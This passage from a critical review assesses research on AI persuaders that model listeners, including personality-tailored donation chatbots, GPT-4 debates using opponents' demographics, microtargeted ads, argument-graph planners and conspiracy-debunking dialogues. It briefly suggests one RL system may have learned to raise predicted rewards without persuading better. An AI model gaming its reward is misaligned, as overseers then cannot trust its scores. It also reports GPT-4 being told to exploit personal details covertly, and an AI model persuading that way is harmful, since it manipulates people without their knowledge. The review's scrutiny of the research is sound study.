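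How much accuracy a persuader needs depends on how differently people respond. Suppose the two types in the first section's invented example are people above and below the middle on extraversion, and scores follow a bell curve. With an R² of 0.83, the persuader would put about 86% of listeners in the correct half and gain 5.5 of the possible 7.5 percentage points. With an R² of 0.387, those figures would fall to 71% and 3.2 points. If the true R² were 0.1, they would be about 60% and 1.5 points. These gains assume that extraverts and introverts need different messages, which the PersuasionForGood data could not establish.

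Zeng and colleagues defend re-estimating personality at every turn by citing psychologists who think that people express their personality differently in different situations. The psychologists may well be right, but the network learned from one fixed set of scores per person, so its training contained no information about how anyone's personality shifts during a conversation.

### Giving the profile to the persuader

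Zeng's 2026 system comes closer to a real test of tailoring, because the profile goes to the component that chooses the strategy. The profile is also much larger, with 81 numbers representing 25 numerical and seven categorical measures from the survey. The system estimates all 81, picks one of 27 strategies, and then finds a suitable message among those that human persuaders wrote.

A language model, Mistral 7B, plays the listener. Zeng generated 1,000 such conversations for training and 240 to test each version of the system. The reward combines predicted agreement and predicted donations, each weighted 0.4, with a penalty weighted 0.2 for listeners changing their minds. The penalty is sensible, since many of Wang and colleagues' listeners promised money and then didn't give it.

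Versions with the profile generally earned higher predicted rewards than versions without it. But the predictor of agreement, with two-fifths of the reward's weight, had an R² of about 0.015, which Zeng could not distinguish from zero. The predictor of changed minds had an R² of 0.063. A high-scoring system may have learned to raise its predicted rewards without becoming more persuasive. Zeng acknowledges that the evaluation relies on predicted rewards rather than human feedback, and that errors in the predictors could spread to the policy.

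The simulated listener also makes personality estimates hard to test, because Mistral 7B never filled in the survey and its estimated profile has no true scores to match. In the paper's sample dialogue, it also responds as if it were the persuader. When asked how much it would like to give, it replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and explains how many children this would feed. The system labels the reply as an offer to donate.

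### Mood, politeness and doubt

Other designers have focused on mood and manner. In 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to make donation chatbots polite and empathetic, reasoning that even compelling arguments can fail to change someone's intentions. *DialogXpert* (2025) describes a system for "emotion-aware" conversations that turns each donation strategy into a short instruction for a language model. One instruction is to affirm the listener's views or experiences to build trust, and another is to ask why they might be hesitant.

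A persuader can ask people why they are hesitating and get a direct answer, but few people would tell a charity how neurotic they are. The agent in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) relies on such answers, switching between emotional and logical appeals according to what the listener seems to want. In one example, the listener has never heard of Save the Children and wants more information, so the agent explains that $2 can buy a child's school supplies for a week. The listener replies, "Maybe. How do I know my money isn't going to waste?"

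A persuader can notice that doubt without a personality score. The agent's designers found that it tried to learn why users were sceptical and to address their concerns. Language models given only written instructions often gave up too soon. Versions without reinforcement learning either became too aggressive after a refusal or failed to adapt. These comparisons suggest that training helps an agent respond to a listener's state, but the example conversations can't show that switching appeals produced a donation.

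### Profiles built from past posts

In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used people's past online comments to predict which arguments would persuade them. Many people have written thousands of comments online, while a conversation about a donation may last only ten turns. The data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment responsible, and the task is to predict whether a given comment will earn one.

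The average poster's history runs to hundreds of entries, so the system first generates a question to guide its search. For a post on healthcare policy, the question might be whether the poster values individual autonomy over collective benefit. The system uses the question to retrieve relevant entries, and a language model summarises them in a short profile. Another model makes the prediction from the profile, the post and the comment. To train the summariser, the researchers generated several profiles for each post and rewarded the ones that led to better predictions. They also kept each poster's data in either the training set or the test set, never both, which rules out the kind of leak that may have inflated KDDI's personality figures.

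They tested the profiles with three language models and reported F1 scores and AUC. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | F1, no profile | F1, profile | AUC, no profile | AUC, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
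| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

The main result is that F1 rose from 0.328 to 0.466 with the larger Llama model. But F1 depends partly on how often a model predicts a change of mind, so a model that does so too rarely can raise its score just by answering "yes" more often. AUC doesn't depend on this, and it rose by only 0.029 with the Llama model and fell slightly with GPT-4o mini. The profiles therefore seem to contain some useful information, but much less than one would infer from the F1 scores.

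Profiles limited to demographic facts such as age and gender did worse. With the larger Llama model, they gave an F1 of 0.384, which was better than no profile but well below the trained one. With GPT-4o mini, they cut F1 from 0.253 to 0.077. Park and colleagues also sorted the contents of their profiles into values, emotional characteristics, ways of thinking, personality traits and interests, but no category helped consistently. Information about how people reason, for example, was associated with better predictions for some political posts and worse ones for some moral posts. This is a problem for a designer who wants to measure five traits once and use them on every topic.

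The past posts that were useful also differed across the three models. The researchers scored each post by how good the predictions were when the profile included it, and the rankings from different models were almost uncorrelated (-0.005 to 0.083). Park and colleagues conclude that each predictor needs its own retrieval system. The scores could also be mostly noise, since each is based on only nine generated profiles. If a post really showed what would persuade someone, it would probably help more than one model at least some of the time. The trained search questions were also barely better than chance at finding high-scoring posts, scoring 0.621 on a scale where random selection gets 0.608 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

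Even an accurate predictor of this kind might not help a persuader choose an argument. Some posters award deltas freely and others almost never do, so a model can improve its overall score by learning who is easily persuaded. That would be a main effect, like agreeable people giving more to charity. To be useful for tailoring, the model has to rank the comments on one person's post correctly, and rank them differently for someone else with the same opinion.

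## Experiments that gave language models a listener's personal details

The KDDI systems had to guess a listener's personality from a few lines of chat, and nobody tested them on real listeners. In several 2022 and 2023 experiments with language models, participants gave their attributes in surveys, so the researchers didn't have to infer them, and real people judged or argued against what the models wrote. These experiments provide the strongest evidence from human participants that knowing a listener's attributes helps a persuader.

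### Putting the profile in the prompt

The researchers described the listener in the prompt, the instructions a model receives before it writes. This requires no training. Jones and Bergen (2024) explain in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that a language model's output is highly sensitive to its context, so a few facts about a listener can change the message.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate GPT-4 or each other. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), prints GPT-4's instructions in full. The researchers gave GPT-4 a topic and a side, and asked for an argument of one or two sentences. In half of GPT-4's debates, they also listed the opponent's gender, age, race, education, employment status and political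 orientation, with the last marked "important!". They told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to persuade the opponent, without ever revealing that it had these details.

These instructions don't specify which argument suits a retired Republican or a young woman with a degree, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned in training. The STOP letters, by contrast, followed rules written for each kind of smoker. Leaving the choice to the model makes tailoring very easy, but researchers can't see whether or how the model used a particular fact.

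Giving a model more details about a reader doesn't necessarily improve its tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had planned to give ChatGPT several of a reader's personality traits at once. But ChatGPT wrote one sentence for openness, another for extraversion and another for conscientiousness, instead of a single message for a combined profile such as a curious introvert. The researchers therefore used one trait per person.

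### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Each participant gave the six personal details in a survey and was then paired with another participant or GPT-4. Each pair got one of 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and the researchers assigned the sides at random, regardless of what the participants believed.

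Participants first had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again.

The experiment used a two-by-two design, varying whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4 and whether the opponent had the participant's personal details. Each of the four combinations had 150 debates. In human-human debates with personal details, only one person saw the other's details, and the researchers counted only the opinion of the person who saw none.

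To measure persuasion, the researchers converted every rating into agreement with the opponent's side. For example, a participant assigned to argue for school uniforms who rated their agreement with uniforms 4 out of 5 would get a score of 2, because the opponent argued against them. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each condition changed the odds of a higher final score, given the starting score.

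| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with details vs humans without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without details vs humans without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Humans with details vs humans without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with details vs GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The main result is the 81.2% in the first row. If half of the people who debated a human ended above some point on the scale, an increase of that size would put 64% above it. But this comparison is between GPT-4 with the details and humans without them, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4 being a better debater.

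The last row shows the added effect of the personal details. An increase of 48.7% would raise that half to about 60%, a large gain from six facts that any pollster collects. But the interval runs from 49% to 69%, so the experiment can't rule out that the details had no effect.

Salvi and colleagues reported this difference as significant in both the working paper and the 2025 article, with a p-value of 0.04. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* stating that a calculation error had produced that value and that the correct one is 0.07. They now say they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. By then, others had already repeated the original claim. Noels and colleagues, for example, write in their survey that the personal information significantly improved GPT-4's success.

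The correction shouldn't change anyone's mind very much, because a p-value of 0.04 was already weak support for a big claim and 0.07 is only slightly weaker. The best estimate is still that the personal details helped, but the experiment was too small to establish this with confidence. Judging from the width of the interval, it would have needed roughly 350 debates per condition, instead of 150, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 48.7%.

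Human debaters did not detectably benefit from the same details, and may have done slightly worse with them. They had no extra time to read the details or work out how to use them, a disadvantage GPT-4 didn't share. Salvi and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This conclusion depends on the difference between GPT-4's gain of 48.7% and the humans' loss of 15.7%, both of which are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference, so this conclusion is also borderline.

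The raw changes in opinion were small. In the working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. Those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details moved an average of 0.14 points towards their opponent's side, the only condition with an average shift in that direction. With 150 debates, a shift of 0.14 is not clearly different from zero.

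Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing their own arguments before reading their opponent's. If so, much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from keeping people from further convincing themselves of a position the researchers had assigned them. Getting someone to donate is a different task, because the listener doesn't have to argue against donating first.

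The researchers also sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people tend to hold opinions on them. GPT-4's advantage over humans was least certain in the group with the strongest opinions, but this is weak evidence that opinion strength mattered, because the grouping correlated very poorly with how strongly the participants themselves felt. It placed abortion and the death penalty in the group with the weakest opinions and school uniforms in the one with the strongest.

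### What the details changed in GPT-4's arguments

If the details made GPT-4 more persuasive, they must have changed its arguments. Salvi and colleagues looked for changes with software that counts kinds of words and scores texts for qualities such as tone and analytical thinking. They found little difference between GPT-4's arguments with the details and without them. GPT-4 was more analytical than the human debaters and used more facts, while the humans told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

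Salvi and colleagues suggest that the personal details affected which issues GPT-4 raised but had little effect on its style. It might argue against school uniforms by talking about cost to one person and about personal freedom to another. Software that measures tone or counts pronouns would miss this difference. The explanation is plausible, but they call the mechanism an open question. Their debates are public, so somebody could check whether the issues GPT-4 raised varied from person to person.

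Another possible explanation has nothing to do with tailoring. In the debates without details, the researchers left the passage about the opponent out of GPT-4's instructions. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the two conditions matched more closely than Hackenburg and Margetts's did. But the omitted passage also contained the only explicit request to persuade the opponent. Without it, GPT-4 was still instructed to argue for its side and answer the opponent's main points.

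Some of the 48.7% could therefore come from telling GPT-4 to persuade. A control with the same request but no personal details would show how much. It's hard to say how much this matters, since a model told to argue one side of a debate will probably try to be convincing anyway.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz and colleagues tested whether people prefer advertisements and political messages written for their psychological profile. They ran four studies, and the first and third had several parts. The reported total is 1,788 participants, but the 297 people in the last study had also taken part in earlier ones, so the number of different people was about 1,500.

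| Study | Participants | Messages | What they compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | 120 and 471 | iPhone ads | Versions for opposite ends of a trait | Ratings |
| 2 | 192 | Ads for trainers, exercise messages, climate appeals | Versions for different profiles | Ratings |
| 3a and 3b | 192 and 196 | iPhone ads, climate speeches | Versions for different profiles, shown one at a time | Ratings and stated willingness to pay or donate |
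| 3c | 320 | iPhone ads, climate speeches | One of two versions per person | Ratings and stated willingness to pay or donate |
| 4 | 297 | Ads for a trip to Rome and for trainers | A personalised ad and a generic one | Ratings and stated willingness to pay |

None of the outcomes was behaviour. Participants said how much they would spend or donate, but nobody bought or gave anything.

The prompts were very short. For extraverts, the researchers asked GPT-3 to "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and for introverts, the prompt described someone "reserved and quiet". In the first study, participants saw both versions and marked on a scale which one they found more effective. Participants who were more extraverted tended to favour the ad written for extraverts. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but agreeableness made no detectable difference.

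Across all the studies, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant. Chance alone would produce one or two, so these results are much harder to dismiss as luck than the interactions Wang and colleagues found in the donation dialogues.

Most of these experiments don't measure what a charity or a campaign would gain from knowing its listeners. The first three studies compare a message that fits the reader with one that fits somebody else, which can exaggerate the value of tailoring. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of their effect comes from well-matched messages and how much from mismatched ones.

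The effects on money were also weaker than the effects on ratings. In study 3a, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than another was willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. In study 3c, each participant saw only one version, as they would in real life. People still rated the matching version higher, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

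The fourth study is the most useful here because it had a generic control. The researchers already had the participants' personality scores from six to nine months earlier. They picked each person's most extreme trait out of openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and had ChatGPT write an ad tailored to that trait. Each participant then rated this ad and a generic one, in random order.

For the trip to Rome, people whose first ad was personalised rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and were willing to spend $117 more. When the researchers compared each person's answers to the two ads, the differences were smaller, at 0.24 points and $58, but still significant. For the trainers, personalisation had no significant effect on ratings or willingness to pay. Matz and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a holiday gives a writer more to personalise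 than trainers do.

The personalised and generic ads may have differed in more than their fit with the reader. In the paper's printed examples, the generic ad for Rome has about 70 words, and the three personalised ones have between 95 and 120. The generic ad lists sights and food and ends in hashtags. The ad for careless people promotes sleeping in and getting lost in the cobbled streets, which might appeal to careful people too. These are only four ads out of hundreds, but if they are typical, readers may have preferred the personalised ones because they were longer and livelier.

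The generic ads were also untested first drafts. ChatGPT wrote five for each product, and the researchers gave each participant one at random. A company that tested its generic ads would have a stronger alternative to personalisation.

### Political advertisements and openness

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took a similar approach to political ads in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, focusing on openness, which covers how much people seek out new experiences. In two studies, British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten real Facebook ads, which a language model had already scored for how much they should appeal to open people. Participants gave higher ratings to ads whose scores were close to their own openness.

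In two more studies, the researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The prompt defined openness in a short paragraph, then asked the model to rephrase the ad. Around 800 people rated each model's ads from 1 to 5. With ChatGPT, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by 0.03. With GPT-3, the effect was 0.01 and not quite significant.

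Noels and colleagues cite this as evidence that more advanced models are more persuasive. But only the ChatGPT prompt included a request for an ad that was "slightly more persuasive" to its target audience, so the two models had different tasks. ChatGPT's two versions of each ad also differed more from each other than the other model's did, which may have been due to the model or the prompt.

An effect of 0.03 is tiny, and ordinary use would probably achieve less, because the researchers tested the ten pairs of ads that differed most in openness. They argue that small effects matter in close elections. In a simulation, replacing a typically mismatched ad with a perfectly matched one persuaded another 2,490 people out of every 100,000.

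The simulation counted people as "persuaded" if their rating of the ad passed the midpoint of the scale. That overstates the result, because it didn't measure whether they changed their opinion or their vote. Simchon and colleagues defend the ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which perceived persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The ratings are therefore informative, but that correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation. These studies also lacked a generic ad for comparison, the same problem as in Matz and colleagues' first three studies.

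### Tests with newer models

All of these results come from old models. Matz et al. and Simchon et al. used versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT from early 2023 or before, and the debates used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models might make better use of a profile, or they might argue so well without one that it adds less.

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) ran a close repeat of the debate experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o mini. They gave it people's demographic details and personality, and tested personalised arguments, made-up statistics and a mixture of the two. In live debates, the mixture was more persuasive than fixed arguments written by humans. According to Noels and colleagues, personalisation alone could do worse than a simple baseline. But the experiment had only 33 participants, far too few to settle a question that was still open after an experiment with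 900.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used much richer profiles, covering people's morals, aspirations and personality. Beliefs shifted by an average of 15.7 points in conversations with GPT-4o, and by 15.8 when 115 new participants talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice between these two models seems to have made little difference. Both models had the profiles, so these results don't show what the profiles added.

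Larger experiments on political messages, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, have found little or no gain in persuasion from using personal details. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no gain, but they caution in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that other approaches might well succeed.

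## The case for tracking the listener's beliefs and concerns

Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 its opponents' age, race and politics, but not why they held their opinions. On a second view of listener modelling, a persuader most needs to know those reasons. The persuader should find out which premises the listener accepts and which concerns keep them from agreeing, after which the listener's personality matters little.

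Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg give two examples in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021). In the first, a health advisor wants a student to join a programme to quit smoking. The student might believe that quitting would make them eat less and lose too much weight, or eat more and gain too much. The student worries about weight and anxiety in both cases, but each belief calls for a different reply. In the second, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by who is probably a professor. The professor may well believe that the hospital funds both cancer research and hearing equipment, but is likely to care more about the research.

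The three researchers call these two things beliefs and concerns. They assume that beliefs change during a conversation but that concerns don't, at least in a short one. Concerns are therefore closer to attributes than to state, although they are tied to a topic, unlike an attribute such as extraversion.

### Arguments, attacks and beliefs

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg work in computational persuasion, in which a program calculates which argument to use next. Their program starts from an argument graph, where each point is an argument and each arrow shows one argument attacking another. In the standard theory, the arrows alone determine which arguments win. In the simplest case, an argument wins if the speaker can defeat everything that attacks it. Hadoux and colleagues keep the graph but drop that rule, because people often still disagree after they run out of objections.

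The system opens by stating its goal, the claim the listener is meant to accept, and shows a menu of objections. The listener can pick as many as they like, say that they agree, or say that they disagree but none of the objections fits. The system answers with counterarguments from the graph, shows the objections to those, and so on.

Each argument $A$ also has a probability, which represents how strongly the listener believes it. Above 0.5 the listener believes the argument to some degree, and below 0.5 they disbelieve it. When the listener believes at least one of an argument's attackers, the system lowers its estimate:

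$$\text{attacked}(A) = \text{initial}(A) \times \prod_{B \text{ attacks } A} \bigl(1 - \text{initial}(B)\bigr)$$

A dialogue about university fees in Britain might involve three arguments. The goal is that universities should continue charging students £9,000 a year. The objection is that fees leave graduates with massive debts, and the reply is that students should regard university as an investment in their future. If we use numbers from an example in the paper, the listener believes the goal at 0.8, the objection at 0.6 and the reply at 0.7. Raising the objection lowers belief in the goal to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.32. The reply then lowers belief in the objection in the same way, from 0.6 to 0.18.

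After the system answers the objection, a second formula restores some of the listener's belief in the goal. As published, the formula gives 0.88, which is higher than the listener's starting belief, although the researchers say that a defended argument should end up below its original level. Their example reaches 0.71, but only by letting the objection recover, contrary to the formula.

Both versions of the formula make people look easy to persuade. In the example, even the more cautious version would raise a listener's belief from 0.1 to 0.59 after a single objection and reply. The researchers concede that nobody has checked this kind of formula against real changes of belief.

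### Concerns and the search for the next argument

When several replies answer the same objection, the system prefers the one that addresses what the listener cares about. It scores each reply by the share of people like the listener who would rank its concern above those of the other replies it could use. Suppose one reply to the debt objection is about employment and the other is about government finances. If a quarter of similar people care more about government finances, the employment reply scores 0.75 and the other 0.25.

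The system calculates the reward by multiplying the average concern score for the conversation by the predicted final belief in the goal. If that belief is 0.71 with either reply, the reply about employment gets a reward of about 0.53 and the one about government finances gets about 0.18. An argument therefore gets a high reward only if it is convincing and addresses something the listener cares about.

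A reply can lead to new objections, so the system has to look several moves ahead. There are far too many possible conversations to search them all, so the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to explore a sample. It picks a promising reply, plays out the rest of the conversation with a simulated listener, and passes the final reward back to the moves that led there. After 1,000 simulated conversations, it makes the move with the highest reward.

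The simulated listener follows simple rules. It draws a belief for each possible objection from survey data, ranks the objections it believes by strength of belief and by concern, and raises a random number of them, starting from the top. The number is random to allow for people who keep some of their objections to themselves. Participants waited between half a second and five seconds for each answer.

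### The experiment on university fees

The researchers wrote 146 arguments about fees and arranged them in two graphs, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them. The rest of the data came from people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Eighty people rated their belief in each argument, and at least 40 chose which concerns it touched on, such as fairness, student finances or the economy. Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance, on average putting education first and government finances last.

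For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 261 British participants and kept the data from 245. Each participant marked their opinion on a slider from −3 to 3, and the system argued the opposite side. It planned its arguments for 126 participants and picked them at random for the other 119. Both versions used the same graphs and menus.

| | Planned arguments | Random arguments |
|---|---|---|
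| Average change towards the goal | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the goal | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from the goal | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average change when arguing for keeping fees | 0.146 | 0.094 |
| Average change when arguing for abolishing fees | 0.224 | 0.309 |
| Conversations in which every objection was answered | 82.5% | 64.7% |

Hadoux and colleagues conclude that their results suggest the planned version is better, because the change in belief was statistically significant with planned arguments but not with random ones. But two results that barely differ can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The relevant measure is the difference between the two average changes, 0.162 and 0.139, which is 0.023 on a scale six points wide. The published averages imply that chance alone would typically produce a gap of at least 0.035. The journal version of the paper also reports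 that participants' final opinions did not differ significantly between the two systems.

The random version was a poor generic control because it left at least one of the listener's objections unanswered in about a fifth of its conversations, compared with about 2% for the planned version. Any advantage of planning might therefore come from answering more objections, which doesn't require a listener model. A fairer control would answer every objection with the counterargument that most people find convincing.

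It's also hard to attribute a small advantage to knowledge of the individual's beliefs, because the system had so little information about them. It asked listeners for their opinion on fees, but used the survey data instead of asking for their beliefs about the other arguments. Its only other information about a particular listener's views came from the objections they picked, and the random version responded to those too.

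The system predicted each listener's concerns from a ten-question Big Five test and facts such as age, sex and number of children. Much of its information about each listener was therefore the kind that trait-based systems use. This is consistent with the idea that concerns matter, since personality might be an easy way to guess them. But the researchers did not check whether the predicted concerns matched the ones that guided people's choices in these conversations.

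The experiment can't separate the effect of beliefs from that of concerns either. The researchers say this would require one version that used only beliefs and another that used only concerns, and they tested neither. The separate evidence is better for concerns. An earlier system by Hadoux and Hunter, described in *Comfort or safety?* (2019), used only concerns to choose arguments about cycling to work. In a study of 100 people, it was more persuasive than a system that chose at random. According to the journal version, a later chatbot that let people type their own objections also did better than a baseline when it used concerns. But any sensible way of choosing arguments can look good against a random baseline, as the invented example in the first section showed.

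A fixed graph also misses some objections. In 15% of conversations with the planned system, listeners said they disagreed but that none of the objections on the menu was theirs, even though the graph had 146 arguments. Language models trained to predict a listener's objections may ease this problem, since nobody has to write every objection in advance.

### Persona and the listener's confidence

The fees system took its beliefs about most arguments from a survey of other people. Persona, the framework that Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) present in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, is designed to learn them from the listener. It keeps a list of possible listener models, each a complete set of claims that the listener might hold true or false. It gives each model a probability and revises all the probabilities after every argument. This explicit listener model has almost the same form as the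 running estimate $b_t$ in the first section.

Suppose the system or the listener puts forward an argument $A$, and the listener believes it with probability $p$. Persona updates the probability of each model $m$ as follows:

$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p \, \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{if } A \text{ is true in } m \\[2ex] (1-p) \, \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{1 - P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

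Here $P_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the total probability of the models in which the argument is true. After the update, that total is $p$. The listener's latest rating of an argument therefore replaces the system's earlier estimate for it, and the old estimates only determine how probability is divided among the models in which the argument is true and among those in which it is false.

The system learns $p$ by asking listeners how confident they are, but people don't use probabilities consistently. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Persona corrects for this with a weighting function. For $p$ above 0.5, the confidence $\sigma$ that a person reports is

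$$\sigma = s + (1 - s)(2p - 1)^r$$

and a similar formula covers lower values. The number $s$ is the confidence that this person reports when $p$ is 0.5, and $r$ controls how strongly they distort probabilities. Persona estimates both for each listener and works backwards from $\sigma$ to $p$.

In an example from the paper, $s$ is 0.5, $r$ is 1.5, and the listener reports a confidence of 0.6 in the system's first argument. The formula gives a $p$ of about 0.67. There are eight possible models, each with an initial probability of 0.125. The argument is true in two of them, which rise to 0.335 each, while the other six fall to 0.055 each. The listener then makes a counterargument with a $p$ of 0.9. It is true in two of those six models, which rise to 0.45 each, while the two models where the system's argument is true fall to 0.038 each.

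Tang and colleagues tested Persona with 200 people and kept the data from 184. Participants talked with an AI assistant called Blitzcrank about whether Luminara Gardens, a fictional venue, would suit a company team-building event. In each of up to five rounds, they rated their confidence in Blitzcrank's argument, picked one of three counterarguments, and ranked four perspectives on the venue by how much they agreed with each. The researchers fitted $s$ and $r$ to each person's earlier rounds and used the fitted values to predict that person's next ranking.

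Persona's predictions were significantly closer to people's rankings than those of two older methods by Hunter. They also beat a version with the same $s$ and $r$ for everybody, and one with no weighting function, in rounds two to four but not in round five. So adapting to how a person uses the confidence scale seems to help somewhat. But when the researchers asked participants to rank the arguments themselves by how much they believed them, Persona was no better than the version without weighting (p = 0.57). This test is more important for persuasion, because a planner like the one for university fees needs beliefs about arguments.

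Persona also requires a lot of effort from listeners, who must give a confidence rating in every round. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg avoided asking about each argument because they feared that people would lose interest. The Persona study didn't test whether a better model of the listener makes the system more persuasive, and the researchers leave that for future work.

### Conspiracy theories and people's own reasons

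A persuader can learn somebody's reasons by asking for them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe, in their own words, the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then received each person's description and tried to talk them out of the theory. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the researchers instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them.

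Belief in the chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. This is a much clearer result than any from the argument graphs, and it's surprising given earlier work in psychology. On an influential view, people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a psychological need, such as the need to feel secure or knowledgeable, so facts shouldn't have much effect. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change such beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general.

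Pennycook told Neuroscience News that earlier debunkers had to guess what people believed. GPT-4 Turbo was given the listener's own account of their belief and reasons before its first message, so it didn't need to spend any turns finding them out. That account served as the listener model, and GPT-4 Turbo adapted implicitly to the rest of the conversation. It used no graph or probabilities, and it didn't have to choose from a menu of 146 arguments.

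Pennycook, quoted by MIT Sloan, takes the result to mean that evidence matters a great deal, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". The experiment supports the first part of that claim better than the condition he attaches to it. The control group talked to the same model about an unrelated subject, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole debunking conversation. In no arm did the model argue against the same theory without the listener's reasons for believing it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much having those reasons added to the effect.

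A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested which part of the conversation produced the effect by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of it. The effect persisted when GPT-4 kept its answers short, when participants knew that it was meant to change their minds, and when the researchers told them to debate it. It also persisted when GPT-4 offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

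This is good evidence that the facts cause the effect. The researchers also found that, of GPT-4's persuasive strategies, only those based on reasoning helped to explain how much people changed their minds. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. These two findings are weaker evidence, since the researchers didn't assign the strategies at random and people aren't always right about what persuaded them, but both findings agree with the main result.

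Another follow-up, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found in a test with 955 people that the effect persists when people think they are talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the approach to beliefs deeply tied to prejudice.

*Just the facts* attributes the effect to "factual, targeted counterarguments", but the experiment supports "factual" much more strongly than "targeted". Its abstract describes an arm without counterevidence but no arm without tailoring. An arm with less tailoring would be easy to run: GPT-4 would learn which theory the participant believes but not why, and would argue against it with the best general evidence, at the same length. To remove the tailoring completely, the researchers would also have to keep GPT-4 from seeing the participant's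 replies, perhaps by showing the participant a conversation GPT-4 had with another believer in the same theory.

A tailored rebuttal could work better than a general one, since someone convinced by one particular photograph may not care about a rebuttal of everything else. The advantage may be smaller for popular theories, because their believers tend to cite the same evidence. If most people who doubt the moon landings mention the waving flag and missing stars, a good general rebuttal would answer most of their reasons without anyone having to ask.

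## Language models trained to predict the listener's objections

A persuader could guess a listener's objections from the topic alone if people who reject a claim tend to give the same few reasons. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small language models to do this. Their persuader lists the objections a listener might have, gets an estimate of how strongly this listener holds each one, and then writes its next argument. The listeners were also language models, both in training and in the main tests, so the results don't show how people would respond.

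### How ToMAP works

The persuader and the listener discuss a controversial claim for three turns each. The listener is instructed to oppose the claim at first. Most topics come from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Park and colleagues used.

Before each of its turns, the persuader uses a prompt to generate reasons why somebody would support the opposite claim, and keeps three of them. In one of the paper's examples, it argues against the office of US vice president. The three predicted objections are that the vice president takes over if the president dies, casts the deciding vote in a tied Senate, and helps with executive and diplomatic duties. The prompt contains the claim but not the conversation, so the predictions don't depend on anything the listener has written.

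A separate program provides the listener-specific part, a prediction of how far the listener agrees with each objection. A text encoder converts the conversation and the objection into lists of numbers, and a small neural network uses them to make the prediction. The researchers trained the network on about 25,000 examples from earlier conversations, in which they had prompted the listener, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its opinions. In the vice-president example, the listener's agreement is 7 out of 8 for the succession, 4 for the deciding vote and 8 for the other duties.

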